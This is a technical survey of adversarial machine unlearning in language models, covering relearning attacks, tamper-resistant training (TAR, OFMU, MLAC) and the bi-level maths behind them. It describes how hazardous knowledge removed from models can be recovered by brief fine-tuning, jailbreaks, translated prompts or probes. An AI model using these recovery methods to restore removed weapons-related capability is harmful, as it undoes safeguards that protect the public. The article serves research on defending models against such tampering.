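# Adversarial unlearning with meta-learning and bi-level optimisation

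## Machine unlearning and how removed knowledge comes back

Machine unlearning removes chosen knowledge from a machine-learning model that has already been trained. Adversarial unlearning developed because ordinary unlearning proved easy to undo, sometimes with a few dozen training examples. While updating the model, the defender repeatedly simulates an attacker trying to restore the knowledge, and searches for weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that store the model's knowledge) from which the attempt fails. Many of these methods borrow techniques from meta-learning, which trains a model's starting weights for how they will behave after further training.

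Privacy was the original motive for machine unlearning. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have their data deleted, and language models can reproduce personal details from their training text, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Negative Preference Optimization*. Copyright raises a similar problem, since models can reproduce passages from novels. Several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*.

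Most work on adversarial unlearning addresses a different risk, that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers usually respond by training the model to refuse such requests, but the knowledge remains in the model, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a refusal) can still extract it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, treat removal as the stronger assurance because prompts cannot extract information that is not in the weights.

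The ideal result of a privacy request is the model that the developer would have got by training from scratch on everything except the data in question. Xu and colleagues' definition of exact unlearning requires the unlearned weights to follow the same probability distribution as the weights from such a retraining. Retraining a large language model for every request is far too expensive, so nearly all practical methods only approximate this result. The ideal is harder to define for dangerous capabilities, because nobody has a list of the documents from which a model learned virology, for example. Developers can avoid this problem by leaving hazardous data out of the first training run, but that doesn't help with models that have already been trained.

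### The ordinary objective and three ways to fill it in

Approximate methods continue training the finished model on two collections of text. The forget set stands for the knowledge to be removed, and the retain set stands for the abilities the model should keep. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write the common objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

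Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ is the retain set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model gets worse at the forget set. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is usually the standard training loss, which falls as the model gets better at the retain set, and $\lambda \geq 0$ sets the weight of the retain term. The two terms do not always conflict. In one set of experiments that Xu and colleagues review, raising the weight on the retain term at first improved both forgetting and general ability, and only further increases made forgetting worse.

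Unlearning methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary prediction loss, so every training step makes the forget text less probable. The reversed loss has no lower bound, and Zhang and colleagues found that its gradient stays strong even on examples the model has already forgotten. The model moves steadily away from its starting point and ends up producing gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

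Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), borrows from methods that train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and keeps only the rejected half. Its forget loss is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the current model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the original model, and $\beta$ is a positive setting. Write $r$ for the ratio of the two probabilities. The gradient of this loss equals the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the model forgets the example, so the push fades once it has done its work.

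Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading a text, rather than training its output probabilities directly. It trains the activations at a chosen layer towards a fixed random vector on forget text, and keeps them close to their original values on retain text. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both RMU and the test that most later work on dangerous knowledge uses.

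### What the benchmarks measure

That test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that stands in for expertise in biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores 25%, and researchers treat a score near that as successful forgetting. Deeb and Roger count 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. They found duplicates, and questions built on a common template that test a skill more than a fact. After filtering these out very aggressively, they kept 785 questions, and they concede that most of what they discarded was probably fine. Xu and colleagues caution that WMDP measures whether a model can answer questions about hazards, not whether it can help anyone carry out a harmful act.

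Researchers use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge, to check whether removal has harmed the rest of what a model knows. A model with a stable MMLU score can still have considerable damage, because the test does not measure fluency and its broad coverage can miss harm to the subjects closest to the removed one. MUSE tests the removal of books and news articles, scoring methods on both copyright and privacy, and contains nothing about weapons. It also evaluates the model before anyone tries to restore the removed material, and Fan and colleagues added relearning attacks to the benchmark to test how well the removal lasted.

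### Two threats and the access each one needs

Knowledge can resurface in an unlearned model by two routes. In the first, a user finds a prompt that draws out knowledge still present in the weights, perhaps by translating the question, supplying related context, or adapting a known jailbreak. Anyone who can prompt the model can try this. A company that hosts its own model can defend against it by filtering inputs and outputs.

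The other route is the relearning attack, in which someone trains the unlearned model a little further until the knowledge returns. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe two attackers who can change the weights in this way. The first has downloaded an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can obtain and modify, and has enough computing power to train it. The second pays for a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a company's model on their own data without receiving the weights. With an open-weight model, the attacker can also read the internal activations and remove any filters, so the developer's only remaining protections are those in the weights.

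Relearning can take very little data and training. Fan and colleagues used NPO to remove the WMDP biology material from Zephyr-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, then trained the result for a single pass over 20, 40 or 60 examples from the forget set. The model went back to giving harmful answers much like those of the original. Relearning may also happen unintentionally. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless and unrelated tasks can also reverse unlearning.

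### The evidence of 2024

The first widely discussed removal of knowledge from a large language model concerned Harry Potter. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) fine-tuned a chat version of Llama-2 with seven billion weights on text in which generic words replaced details specific to the novels. They then had GPT-4 read the model's continuations of Potter-themed sentences and grade how much knowledge of the books each one showed. On this measure, which they named Familiarity, the unlearned model scored 77% lower than the original. Eldan and Russinovich reported a small number of leaks, said that only adversarial probing could settle whether the knowledge was gone, and released the model so that others could try.

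*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether knowledge could be recovered from a Llama-2 model that had been trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The unlearned model still scored below the original when the prompts were translated into Spanish and Russian, and two jailbreak prompts raised its Familiarity score only modestly. Adding a summary of the series or the opening lines of the first book to the prompt also raised the score. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on excerpts from the first three books, using low-rank adapters (LoRA), a method that needs little compute because it trains only a small add-on to the weights. They used either 800 sentences, about 1% of the whole series, or 8,000, about 10%. The larger amount brought the model close to the original Llama-2's score, although a Llama-2 with the same extra training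 still scored higher.

Lynch and colleagues also ran tests that did not use Familiarity, and these were more telling. They wrote 1,239 trivia questions and asked for either a short answer or a choice between two options. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original on the short answers, and the two scored nearly the same on the two-way choices. They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the right answer from the model's activations. For the easier questions, these probes worked as well on the unlearned model as on the original. Their explanation is that a model can lower its Familiarity score by avoiding Potter vocabulary, which the fine-tuning had taught it to do, whereas choosing between A and B requires no such vocabulary. The unlearning also affected neighbouring subjects, with Familiarity falling in four of the five related domains they tested, including English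 mythology and the production of the films.

The fine-tuning result may not be evidence of hidden knowledge, because training a model on three Harry Potter books may simply teach it about Harry Potter. Hu and colleagues raised this objection to Lynch and colleagues' design, noting that the books directly answer some of the test questions. Hu and colleagues designed their own attacks so that the training text would not contain the answers.

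In one experiment, they excluded every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from the Harry Potter relearning data, then checked whether the retrained model could supply the name. In another, they used TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, and held out one book by each author. After light unlearning, the missing names and titles came back more than 70% of the time. Heavier unlearning made recovery harder.

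Their WMDP experiment comes closer to a realistic attack. They removed the biology and cybersecurity material from Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. They picked 15 unlearned questions, gathered public articles on the same general subjects, and had a language model write paragraphs of background knowledge, taking care that none of it answered a test question. For the evaluation they used 70 WMDP questions without the answer options and had a language model grade the written replies from 1 to 10. The average score was 1.27 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning on the harmless background text. Relearning also largely reversed unlearning done with LoRA. The original Zephyr model scored 5.92, the NPO version scored 1, and the relearned version scored 5.08.

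A toy experiment in the same paper suggests why this works. Hu and colleagues had Llama-2 memorise lists of first names containing the repeated pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They retrained it on passages that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had occurred seven times in each list, "Mark" came back in every case after 17 training steps. With three occurrences it came back 23% of the time, and with one, never. Common unlearning losses lower the probability of each word but leave the association between words largely intact, so retraining on one word of a strongly associated pair also restores the other. Retraining on gibberish, which is unrelated to the pair, recovered it in only 9% of trials.

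RMU was a partial exception. Hu and colleagues could easily restore an RMU model's multiple-choice performance, especially if they knew which layer RMU had altered, but they could not get it to write out the missing sentences. High WMDP accuracy after an attack may therefore overstate how much usable knowledge the attacker has regained.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Relearning experiments before late 2024 lacked a point of comparison. If a model recovered after 200 steps of training, researchers could not tell from that number alone whether the steps had uncovered old knowledge or taught the material again. Some defences also work by slowing training, which would lengthen the recovery without removing any knowledge. Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids both problems.

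Removal can be defined using a question whose answer nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. An unlearning process has removed the answer if, apart from the randomness of training, the resulting weights would have been the same had the other answer been true. Formally, $I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$, where $Y$ is the answer, $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another.

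Nobody can compute that quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect independent facts, meaning that knowing all but one of them doesn't help with the last, and split them at random into two sets, $T$ and $V$. The developer applies unlearning to both sets. The attacker then retrains the model on $T$ and tests it on $V$. Because the facts in $T$ don't help with those in $V$, retraining cannot have taught the model the answers to $V$, and any success on $V$ must come from information that remained in the weights after unlearning. Retraining on $T$ can make this information accessible again if unlearning merely suppressed both sets in the same way, because undoing the suppression for one set then tends to undo it for the other.

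Deeb and Roger tested Llama 3 8B on three sets of facts it had learned in pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and the filtered WMDP. In each run, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157. They unlearned from plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that a method could not pass just by making the model worse at one format. They compared RMU, gradient ascent balanced by a retain term, and training on deliberately wrong answers, each at a strength that reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%.

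The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after the attack, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from the original training, it was at least 88% with every method. The need to preserve other abilities does not seem to explain the failure. Even when RMU was applied to the historical dates so strongly that accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, the attack still recovered most of the forgotten dates.

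Two controls support this reading. In the first, the researchers invented names with random birth years and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. It reached 31.2% on the held-out names, a little above guessing, so the attack does not create knowledge. In the second, they taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by training only the second half, which guaranteed that the facts stayed in the first half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on the others quickly raised it to 83%.

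Deeb and Roger found an exception when they taught a model the random birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then unlearned them. The recovery rate stayed under 35% after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, though it remained high after RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, so a later update can erase them. If so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then remove them will make unlearning methods look more effective than they are. Deeb and Roger tried only one such dataset, and the result is sensitive to small flaws in the data. An earlier draft had the opposite result because a few names appeared twice with different birthdays.

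This test also can't confirm that knowledge was removed. High accuracy on $V$ shows that the knowledge was still there, but low accuracy may mean either that it was removed or that each fact is hidden separately, so that uncovering one doesn't help uncover the others. And because the test needs independent facts, it can't check whether a model has lost a general skill such as programming.

### What has changed by 2026

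These results date from 2024, and methods have moved on since. Xu and colleagues, whose survey covers research up to 25 August 2026, still distinguish suppression from removal and still consider a low score on the forget set inadequate evidence of removal without recovery tests. Besides relearning, they list recovery through repeated sampling of answers and through quantisation, the rounding of weights to save memory. They also caution, in the defenders' favour, that some attacks can make a model output text it never learned, so a sound audit needs to include strings that were absent from the training data.

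In 2026, Xiao and colleagues repeated the Deeb and Roger design on Llama-3.1-8B and again found that knowledge removed by older methods can return. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, RMU lowered the model's score from 57.6% to 28.7%, and retraining on the other facts raised it to 54.6%. On the biology part, RMU lowered the score from 64.0% to 26.7%, and retraining raised it only to 49.8%. RMU also lowered the model's MMLU score by almost 20 points in the biology experiment.

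They trace the weakness to the geometry of the model's activations, which vary mostly along a few directions that many different texts share. Ordinary unlearning makes its changes mainly along those directions, and relearning often reversed those changes by more than 90%. Changes along the many minor directions lasted better. Their method confines the forget loss to the minor directions. Combined with two other techniques, it left cybersecurity accuracy at 25.9% after unlearning and 31.6% after the attack, with MMLU within half a point of the original. That is a large improvement over RMU, so the 88% figure no longer describes every method. But this result comes from their own attack, and Deeb and Roger had warned that defences against fine-tuning can fail when an attacker searches widely over training settings.

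### Training against the attacker

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it trains, which Xiao and colleagues do not do during unlearning. The technique comes from image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake one object for another. The defender searches for such changes during training, trains the classifier on the altered images with their correct labels, and repeats the search as the classifier improves. Fan and colleagues point out that a relearning attacker alters the model's weights rather than its input. Simulating relearning faithfully therefore requires a small training run, and the defender has to adjust the model based on the outcome.

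Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a 2017 algorithm, offers a way to do that. It was designed to find starting weights from which a model can learn a new task from only a few examples. MAML copies the current weights, trains the copy for a few steps on a sample task, and measures how well the copy then performs. It uses that measurement to adjust the starting weights so that the next copy will perform better after the same number of steps, and repeats this over many tasks. A defender against relearning uses the same procedure with the opposite aim for the forget set. The copy represents the attacked model, and the defender adjusts the starting weights so that a few steps of relearning leave its performance on the forget set as poor as before, while a retain term protects everything else. This is a bi-level optimisation problem because each adjustment to the starting weights depends on the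 outcome of the attacker's optimisation.

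## Unlearning as a two-level optimisation problem

Ordinary unlearning minimises a forget loss on the weights that the developer is about to release. A defence against relearning has to minimise it on the weights that an attacker will hold after training the released model further. In full, the two-level problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[\ell_f(\phi_a(\theta);D_f)\big]+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta;D_r)\quad\text{where}\quad \phi_a(\theta)\in\arg\min_{\phi\in B_a(\theta)}\ell_a(\phi;D_a)$$

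Here $\theta$ denotes the released weights, and $\ell_f$, $\ell_r$, $D_f$, $D_r$ and $\lambda$ mean the same as in the ordinary objective, so a low forget loss still means successful forgetting. Each $a$ is an attack from the collection $\mathcal{A}$ that the defender prepares for, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that collection. The attacker has a loss $\ell_a$, usually the ordinary training loss, and some data $D_a$. The set $B_a(\theta)$ contains all the weights the attacker can reach from $\theta$ within a given budget, and $\phi_a(\theta)$ is the best of these for the attacker.

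Nobody can compute an attacker's best response when the target is a large language model. The TAR method from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) uses nearly the same objective, but replaces the best response with the result of a fixed attack procedure, such as a set number of training steps.

The problem must include a limit on the attacker's budget, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could train a new model from scratch, and no choice of $\theta$ would prevent that. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore consider attackers with limits such as 500 steps of fine-tuning, and exclude anyone willing to use a large fraction of the original training compute.

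The objective applies the forget loss to the attacked weights and the retain loss to the released weights, because ordinary users receive the released weights and only the attacker has the others. Without the retain loss, a useless model overwritten with random noise would solve the problem, because it resists relearning very well. The objective does not protect the retained abilities once the attack has begun. Tamirisa and colleagues regard this as the attacker's problem, though they acknowledge that it also affects honest users whose fine-tuning data happen to include some forget-set material.

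The defender moves first because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model. The attacker downloads it, studies it and chooses an attack to suit it. Fan and colleagues call the defender the leader and the attacker the follower. Going first is a disadvantage, since for any loss $f$ that depends on both choices,

$$\min_\theta \max_a f(\theta,a)\;\geq\;\max_a\min_\theta f(\theta,a)$$

The left side is the loss when the defender commits first, and the right side is the loss when the attacker does. A developer who tunes a defence to one known attack is solving the easier problem, in which the attacker has already committed. Averaging over a collection of attacks helps, but it does not guarantee protection against the worst case. An attacker needs only one attack that works, and the average loss can be low even when one attack in the collection succeeds every time.

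The two levels reduce to a min-max problem when the two sides have exactly opposed losses on the same data, so that $\ell_a=-\ell_f$ and $D_a=D_f$. The attacker's best response is then whatever maximises the defender's loss. Fan and colleagues write this case for an attacker who adds a change $\delta$ to the weights, with $\rho$ as the limit on its size:

$$\min_\theta\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\leq\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta;D_f)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta;D_r)$$

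Many defences do not fit this special case. A real attacker usually has different data from the defender, and the defender may have good reason to choose a loss other than the negative of the attacker's loss. In TAR's version for hazardous knowledge, the simulated attacker trains the model to predict hazardous text, while the defender tries to keep the model's predictions spread evenly over the vocabulary.

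### What the simulated attacker may change

The most literal inner level fine-tunes a temporary copy of the defended model on forget-set material for $K$ steps. This reproduces the relearning attack, but each update to the defended model then requires $K$ updates to the copy. The protection may also depend on the learning rate, data and optimiser that the defender simulated.

Other methods keep the weights fixed and search for an adversarial input, such as a prompt or a small change to an image, that draws out the forgotten material. This applies the adversarial training used for image classifiers to unlearning. It prepares a model for users who can only send it inputs, but gives no direct reason to expect that the model will resist someone who can train its weights.

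It takes less compute to simulate tampering as a shift in the weights or internal activations, in any direction but of limited size. When the limit is small, a single gradient step finds roughly the worst shift, as in sharpness-aware minimisation. However, a long fine-tuning run can move the weights well beyond the limit. The worst small shift may also be one that no training run would produce, in which case defending against it wastes effort.

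### A model with two weights

A model with two parameters, $p$ and $w$, shows what a defender can gain by taking the attack into account. Its output is $p\times w$, and an output of 1 represents the hazardous knowledge. The attacker's loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(pw-1)^2$. The defender sets $p$ and $w$ before release, and the attacker trains only $w$, starting from $w=0$ with a step size of 0.5. The released model outputs 0 and has a loss of 0.5 for every value of $p$, so testing its output before the attack cannot distinguish between these values.

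With step size $\eta$, each training step multiplies the remaining error, $1-pw$, by $1-\eta p^2$. The loss after $K$ steps is therefore

$$\tfrac12\,(1-\eta p^2)^{2K}$$

With $p=1$, the error halves at every step, and three steps reduce the loss from 0.5 to 0.0078. With $p=0.2$, each step removes only 2% of the error, and after three steps the loss is still 0.443. The attacker would need 103 steps to reach 0.0078.

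This protection depends entirely on the attacker's step size. Only the product $\eta p^2$ matters, so raising the step size from 0.5 to 12.5 exactly cancels the effect of the smaller $p$, and the attacker again needs three steps. The defender has only made $w$ less responsive to training, without removing anything from the model. In a real network, an attacker can't always raise the step size this much, because a step large enough for the slow directions may make training diverge in others. Measuring how much protection remains requires experiments at several learning rates.

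The defender could instead move the starting point further away. Suppose $p$ stays at 1 and the defender releases the model with $w=-1023$. The initial error is now 1,024 rather than 1, and the initial loss is more than 500,000. The error still halves at every step, so the attacker reaches a loss of 0.0078 in 13 steps instead of three. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the initial error, so making that error about a thousand times larger adds only ten steps.

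Plain gradient ascent on a language model does something similar when it pushes the loss on the forget text very high before release. Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR with this difference in mind. It aims to keep the attacker's loss flat at a high value throughout the attack, rather than only raise its starting value.

An ordinary forget loss gives the defender no reason to lower $p$. At $w=0$ the output is 0 for every $p$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $p$ is zero. Only the two-level problem accounts for the attack. After three attack steps the loss is $\tfrac12(1-p^2/2)^6$, and its derivative at $p=1$ is $-0.094$, so a defender who wants the attacked loss to be high will reduce $p$.

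### Computing the defender's gradient

A model with billions of weights has no such simple formula, so the defender has to calculate how a small change in the released weights would alter the loss after the attack. Let the attack consist of $K$ plain gradient steps, with $\phi_0=\theta$ and $\phi_{k+1}=\phi_k-\eta\nabla\ell_a(\phi_k)$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell_f(\phi_K)=(I-\eta H_0)(I-\eta H_1)\cdots(I-\eta H_{K-1})\,\nabla\ell_f(\phi_K)$$

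Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_k$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the attacker's loss at step $k$. Each factor describes how a small change in the weights before one attack step alters the weights after it.

In the two-weight model with $p=1$, the three factors in the gradient with respect to the starting value of $w$ are each 0.5, so their product is 0.125. The gradient at the attacked weights also has size 0.125, so the full outer gradient has size $0.125 \times 0.125 \approx 0.0156$. Moving the starting point has little effect on the final loss because the attack undoes most of the move.

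**Differentiating through every attack step** evaluates the whole product. The Hessian of a model with seven billion weights has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, so nobody computes it in full. The calculation needs only the product of the Hessian with a vector, which takes about as much compute as one extra gradient (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2025, *OFMU*). Memory is the greater obstacle. The calculation works backwards from the end of the attack, so it needs the weights from every step. At two bytes per weight, 64 copies of an eight-billion-weight model take up about a terabyte, not counting activations. Tamirisa and colleagues, who simulated 64-step attacks on a model of that size, had eight GPUs with 640 gigabytes of memory in total. Storing fewer copies and recomputing the rest saves memory but takes longer.

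**The first-order approximation** replaces the whole product with the identity matrix. The defender computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. In the two-weight model this gives 0.125 instead of 0.0156, which has the right sign but is eight times too large. A smaller step would correct the error if there were only one trainable weight, but with billions of weights the error differs from one direction to another, and the combined gradient can point in a quite different direction from the true one.

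The two-weight model also suggests that the first-order approximation exaggerates the benefit of moving the starting point, a tactic that gains only logarithmically many steps, and can understate the benefit of slowing the attacker. At $p=0.2$, the true derivative of the attacked loss with respect to $p$ is $-0.542$. The first-order estimate is $-0.277$, about half of that, because it omits the effect of $p$ on where the attack ends up.

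The straight-through estimator leads to the same formula by a different argument. It expresses the attacked weights as the original weights plus a change, and treats the change as a constant when differentiating. For a fine-tuning attack, the result is exactly the first-order gradient, and TAR uses the estimator to compute it. Because the estimator never needs a derivative of the attack, it also works for attacks with steps that have no useful derivative, such as rounding the weights.

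**Implicit differentiation** ignores the path of the attack and looks only at where it ends. It assumes that the attacker trains until no further improvement is possible, while paying a penalty of $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lVert\phi-\theta\rVert^2$ for moving away from the released weights. At the end point the attacker's gradient and the pull of the penalty cancel out, so $\nabla\ell_a(\phi)+\mu(\phi-\theta)=0$. Differentiating this condition gives the outer gradient as

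$$\Big(I+\tfrac{1}{\mu}H\Big)^{-1}\nabla\ell_f(\phi)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian at the end point. In the two-weight model with $p=1$ and $\mu=1/7$, the attacker stops at $w=0.875$, exactly where three training steps would end, and the gradient has the correct size of 0.0156. The same $\mu$ doesn't work for $p=0.2$. It predicts an output of 0.219 after the attack, whereas three real steps produce only 0.059.

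That mismatch matters for relearning because the method ignores how quickly the attacker progresses. As $\mu$ approaches zero, the attacker fully recovers the knowledge for every nonzero $p$, so a defence that works by slowing the attack appears worthless. Without any penalty, there may be no gradient to follow, because the attacker may reach the same end point from any starting weights.

The costs for one update of the defended model compare as follows.

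| Way of getting the outer gradient | Memory beyond ordinary training | Computation | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attack step | Grows with $K$ | $K$ attack steps and about $K$ Hessian–vector products | Nothing about the simulated attack |
| First-order approximation | A copy of the weights, plus the attacker's optimiser state | $K$ attack steps and one gradient | How the starting weights affect the attack's course |
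| Straight-through estimator | Same as first-order | Same as first-order | Same as first-order |
| Implicit differentiation | Does not grow with $K$ | An attack run to convergence, then repeated Hessian–vector products | The attack's path and speed |

The first-order figures are for a defender who measures the loss only at the end of the attack. A defender who wants the loss to be low at every stage needs gradients at many points, and a simple implementation would keep the calculations for all of them in memory at once. Tamirisa and colleagues avoid this by computing each gradient as the attack proceeds and adding it to a running total.

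### Two-level methods without an attacker

Some unlearning methods use the same mathematics for other purposes. *Learning to Unlearn for Robust Machine Unlearning* (Huang, Foo and Liu, 2024) uses it to make forgetting generalise well. The paper deals with privacy in image classifiers, which must forget randomly chosen training images while the developer has access to only part of the remaining data. The standard of success is a model retrained without those images.

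Each round begins by giving some forget-set images random labels and training a temporary copy of the model on them for one step. The copy is then tested on several batches of retained images, some chosen for their similarity to the forgotten ones and some at random. The update to the real model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tune}}(\theta)+\sum_{i}\mathcal{L}^{i}_{\text{test}}\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{tune}}(\theta)\big)$$

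where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{tune}}$ is the loss on the randomly labelled images, $\alpha$ is the step size of the temporary update, and $\mathcal{L}^{i}_{\text{test}}$ is the loss on the $i$-th batch of retained images. The second term favours weights from which a step of forgetting does little damage to everything else.

Huang and colleagues apply the same scheme to make forgetting more thorough. Their tests are membership-inference models, classifiers that predict from a model's outputs whether it was trained on a given example. They use one to guide the temporary step and another to evaluate the outcome, so the model cannot succeed by passing only one test. When the resulting forgetting gradient conflicts with the retention gradient, they remove the conflicting component from the forgetting gradient before adding the two.

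They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. It had to forget 10% of the training images and could use 30% of the rest. The unlearned model misclassified 4.37% of the forgotten images, compared with 5.24% for the retrained model. Its accuracy on new images was 93.95%, compared with 94.26% for the retrained model, and unlearning took 2.6 minutes instead of 43. When they replaced the two-level scheme with conventional training, the error on the forgotten images rose to 18.09%, far above the retrained model's, and accuracy on new images fell to 90.22%. The look-ahead step therefore helps in this setting.

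OFMU uses the two levels to rank forgetting above retention. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri argue that a weighted sum of the two losses is unstable, because too much weight on forgetting ruins the model and too much on retention leaves the unwanted data in place. They propose to make the model forget first, and then to restore its other abilities using only weights that satisfy the forgetting condition. With $\mathcal{L}_f$ and $\mathcal{L}_r$ as the ordinary prediction losses on the forget and retain sets, so that a high $\mathcal{L}_f$ now means successful forgetting, their problem is

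$$\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_r(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\in\arg\max_{\theta'}\Big[\mathcal{L}_f(\theta')-\beta\,\mathrm{Sim}\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}_f(\theta'),\nabla\mathcal{L}_r(\theta')\big)\Big]$$

$\mathrm{Sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and $-1$ when they point in opposite directions. $\beta$ sets the strength of this term, which favours model weights at which raising the forget loss does not also raise the retain loss.

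Solving the inner problem fully before every outer step would take too much computation, so OFMU takes five steps of gradient ascent on the expression in brackets, $\Phi$, followed by one descent step on $\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)+\rho\lVert\nabla\Phi(\theta)\rVert^2$. In this method, $\rho$ weights a penalty that is zero wherever $\Phi$ is flat, as at a maximum, and $\rho$ increases during training. Differentiating the penalty requires a Hessian–vector product. On a seven-billion-parameter model, each step took 2.85 times as long as a step of gradient ascent, or 4.22 times with ten inner steps. Peak memory was 3.1 times that of a single forward pass, compared with 1.3 times for gradient ascent.

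OFMU's convergence theory is weaker than the paper claims. The gradient of $\Phi$ is zero at minima and saddle points as well as at maxima, as Asif and Mohammadi Amiri acknowledge, and a model that has memorised the forget set is close to a minimum of $\mathcal{L}_f$. They rely on the ascent steps to steer towards maxima, but in their CIFAR-10 experiments a heavy penalty weakened forgetting. The lemma on the inner loop assumes that $\Phi$ is convex, yet its proof uses an inequality that holds for concave functions. For the non-convex case, which includes neural networks, the final bound contains a constant term that further iterations do not reduce, so it does not establish the convergence they claim.

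The experiments are more encouraging about the balance between forgetting and retention. On TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious authors, OFMU and NPO both had a forgetting score of 0.42 when removing 10% of the data from a Llama-2 model with seven billion weights. OFMU preserved more of the model's general usefulness, scoring 0.61 to NPO's 0.54, while a retrained model scored 0.62. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also tried paraphrased questions, questions that required several steps of reasoning, and questions in another language, and OFMU had the best forgetting score on all three. Those scores are hard to compare with the main results, because when 5% of the data was removed, OFMU scored 0.14 on the standard questions and 0.44 on the supposedly harder paraphrases.

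Neither paper tests for relearning or includes a relearning attacker in its formulation. The temporary update in Learning to Unlearn is the defender's forgetting step, and the outer loss measures either what the model has retained or whether a second classifier can still detect the deleted images. A defence against relearning would need a relearning step at the inner level and a forget loss at the outer one. The standard of success differs too. A method could perfectly match a model retrained without certain images and still offer no resistance to relearning, because the retrained model can learn those images later as easily as any others.

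OFMU comes closer because its penalty favours weights where the forget loss is nearly flat, so an attacker starting there has only a small gradient to follow at first. In the two-weight model with $\beta=0$, the penalty at $w=0$ is proportional to $p^2$, so it would push the defender towards a smaller $p$. But the penalty applies only at the released weights, and the loss may become steep again after a few attack steps. Larger steps would also cancel the advantage, as they do for $p=0.2$. Before any attack, OFMU's error rate on the biology part of WMDP was 72.8%, slightly above RMU's 71.3%, but in other researchers' tests, retraining raised RMU's accuracy again.

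## First defences against harmful adaptation: small models from 2022

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) put a simulated attacker in the inner loop before either of these methods, though for a small text classifier. A large pretrained model reduces the labelled data and expertise needed to build a new system, which helps people building harmful systems as much as those building useful ones. The paper proposed task blocking, which aims to remove this advantage for chosen harmful tasks and keep it for everything else.

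Task blocking aims to make adapting a model to a harmful task too expensive to be worthwhile. An attacker who collects more data or trains for longer may still succeed. The defence can't raise the attacker's cost above that of training a new model from scratch, since the attacker could do that instead. The 2023 revision of *Self-Destructing Models* compares this approach with restricted access and export controls, the main policy tools at the time, and argues for new technology to give developers more precise control over what others do with an open model.

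### Blocking one task and keeping another

Henderson and colleagues named their algorithm meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). Adversarial censoring is an older technique that trains a model's internal representation until a classifier cannot identify a sensitive attribute, such as a person's gender, from it. It offers no protection against someone who retrains the representation, so MLAC also simulates that retraining during training.

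Each round follows the copy-and-train procedure adapted from MAML. The copy trains for $K$ steps on labelled examples of the harmful task, the defender changes the original weights to raise the copy's final loss, and the original also trains on the desired task. In simplified form, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\;\ell_d(\theta;D_d)-\lambda\,\ell_h(\phi_K(\theta);D_h)$$

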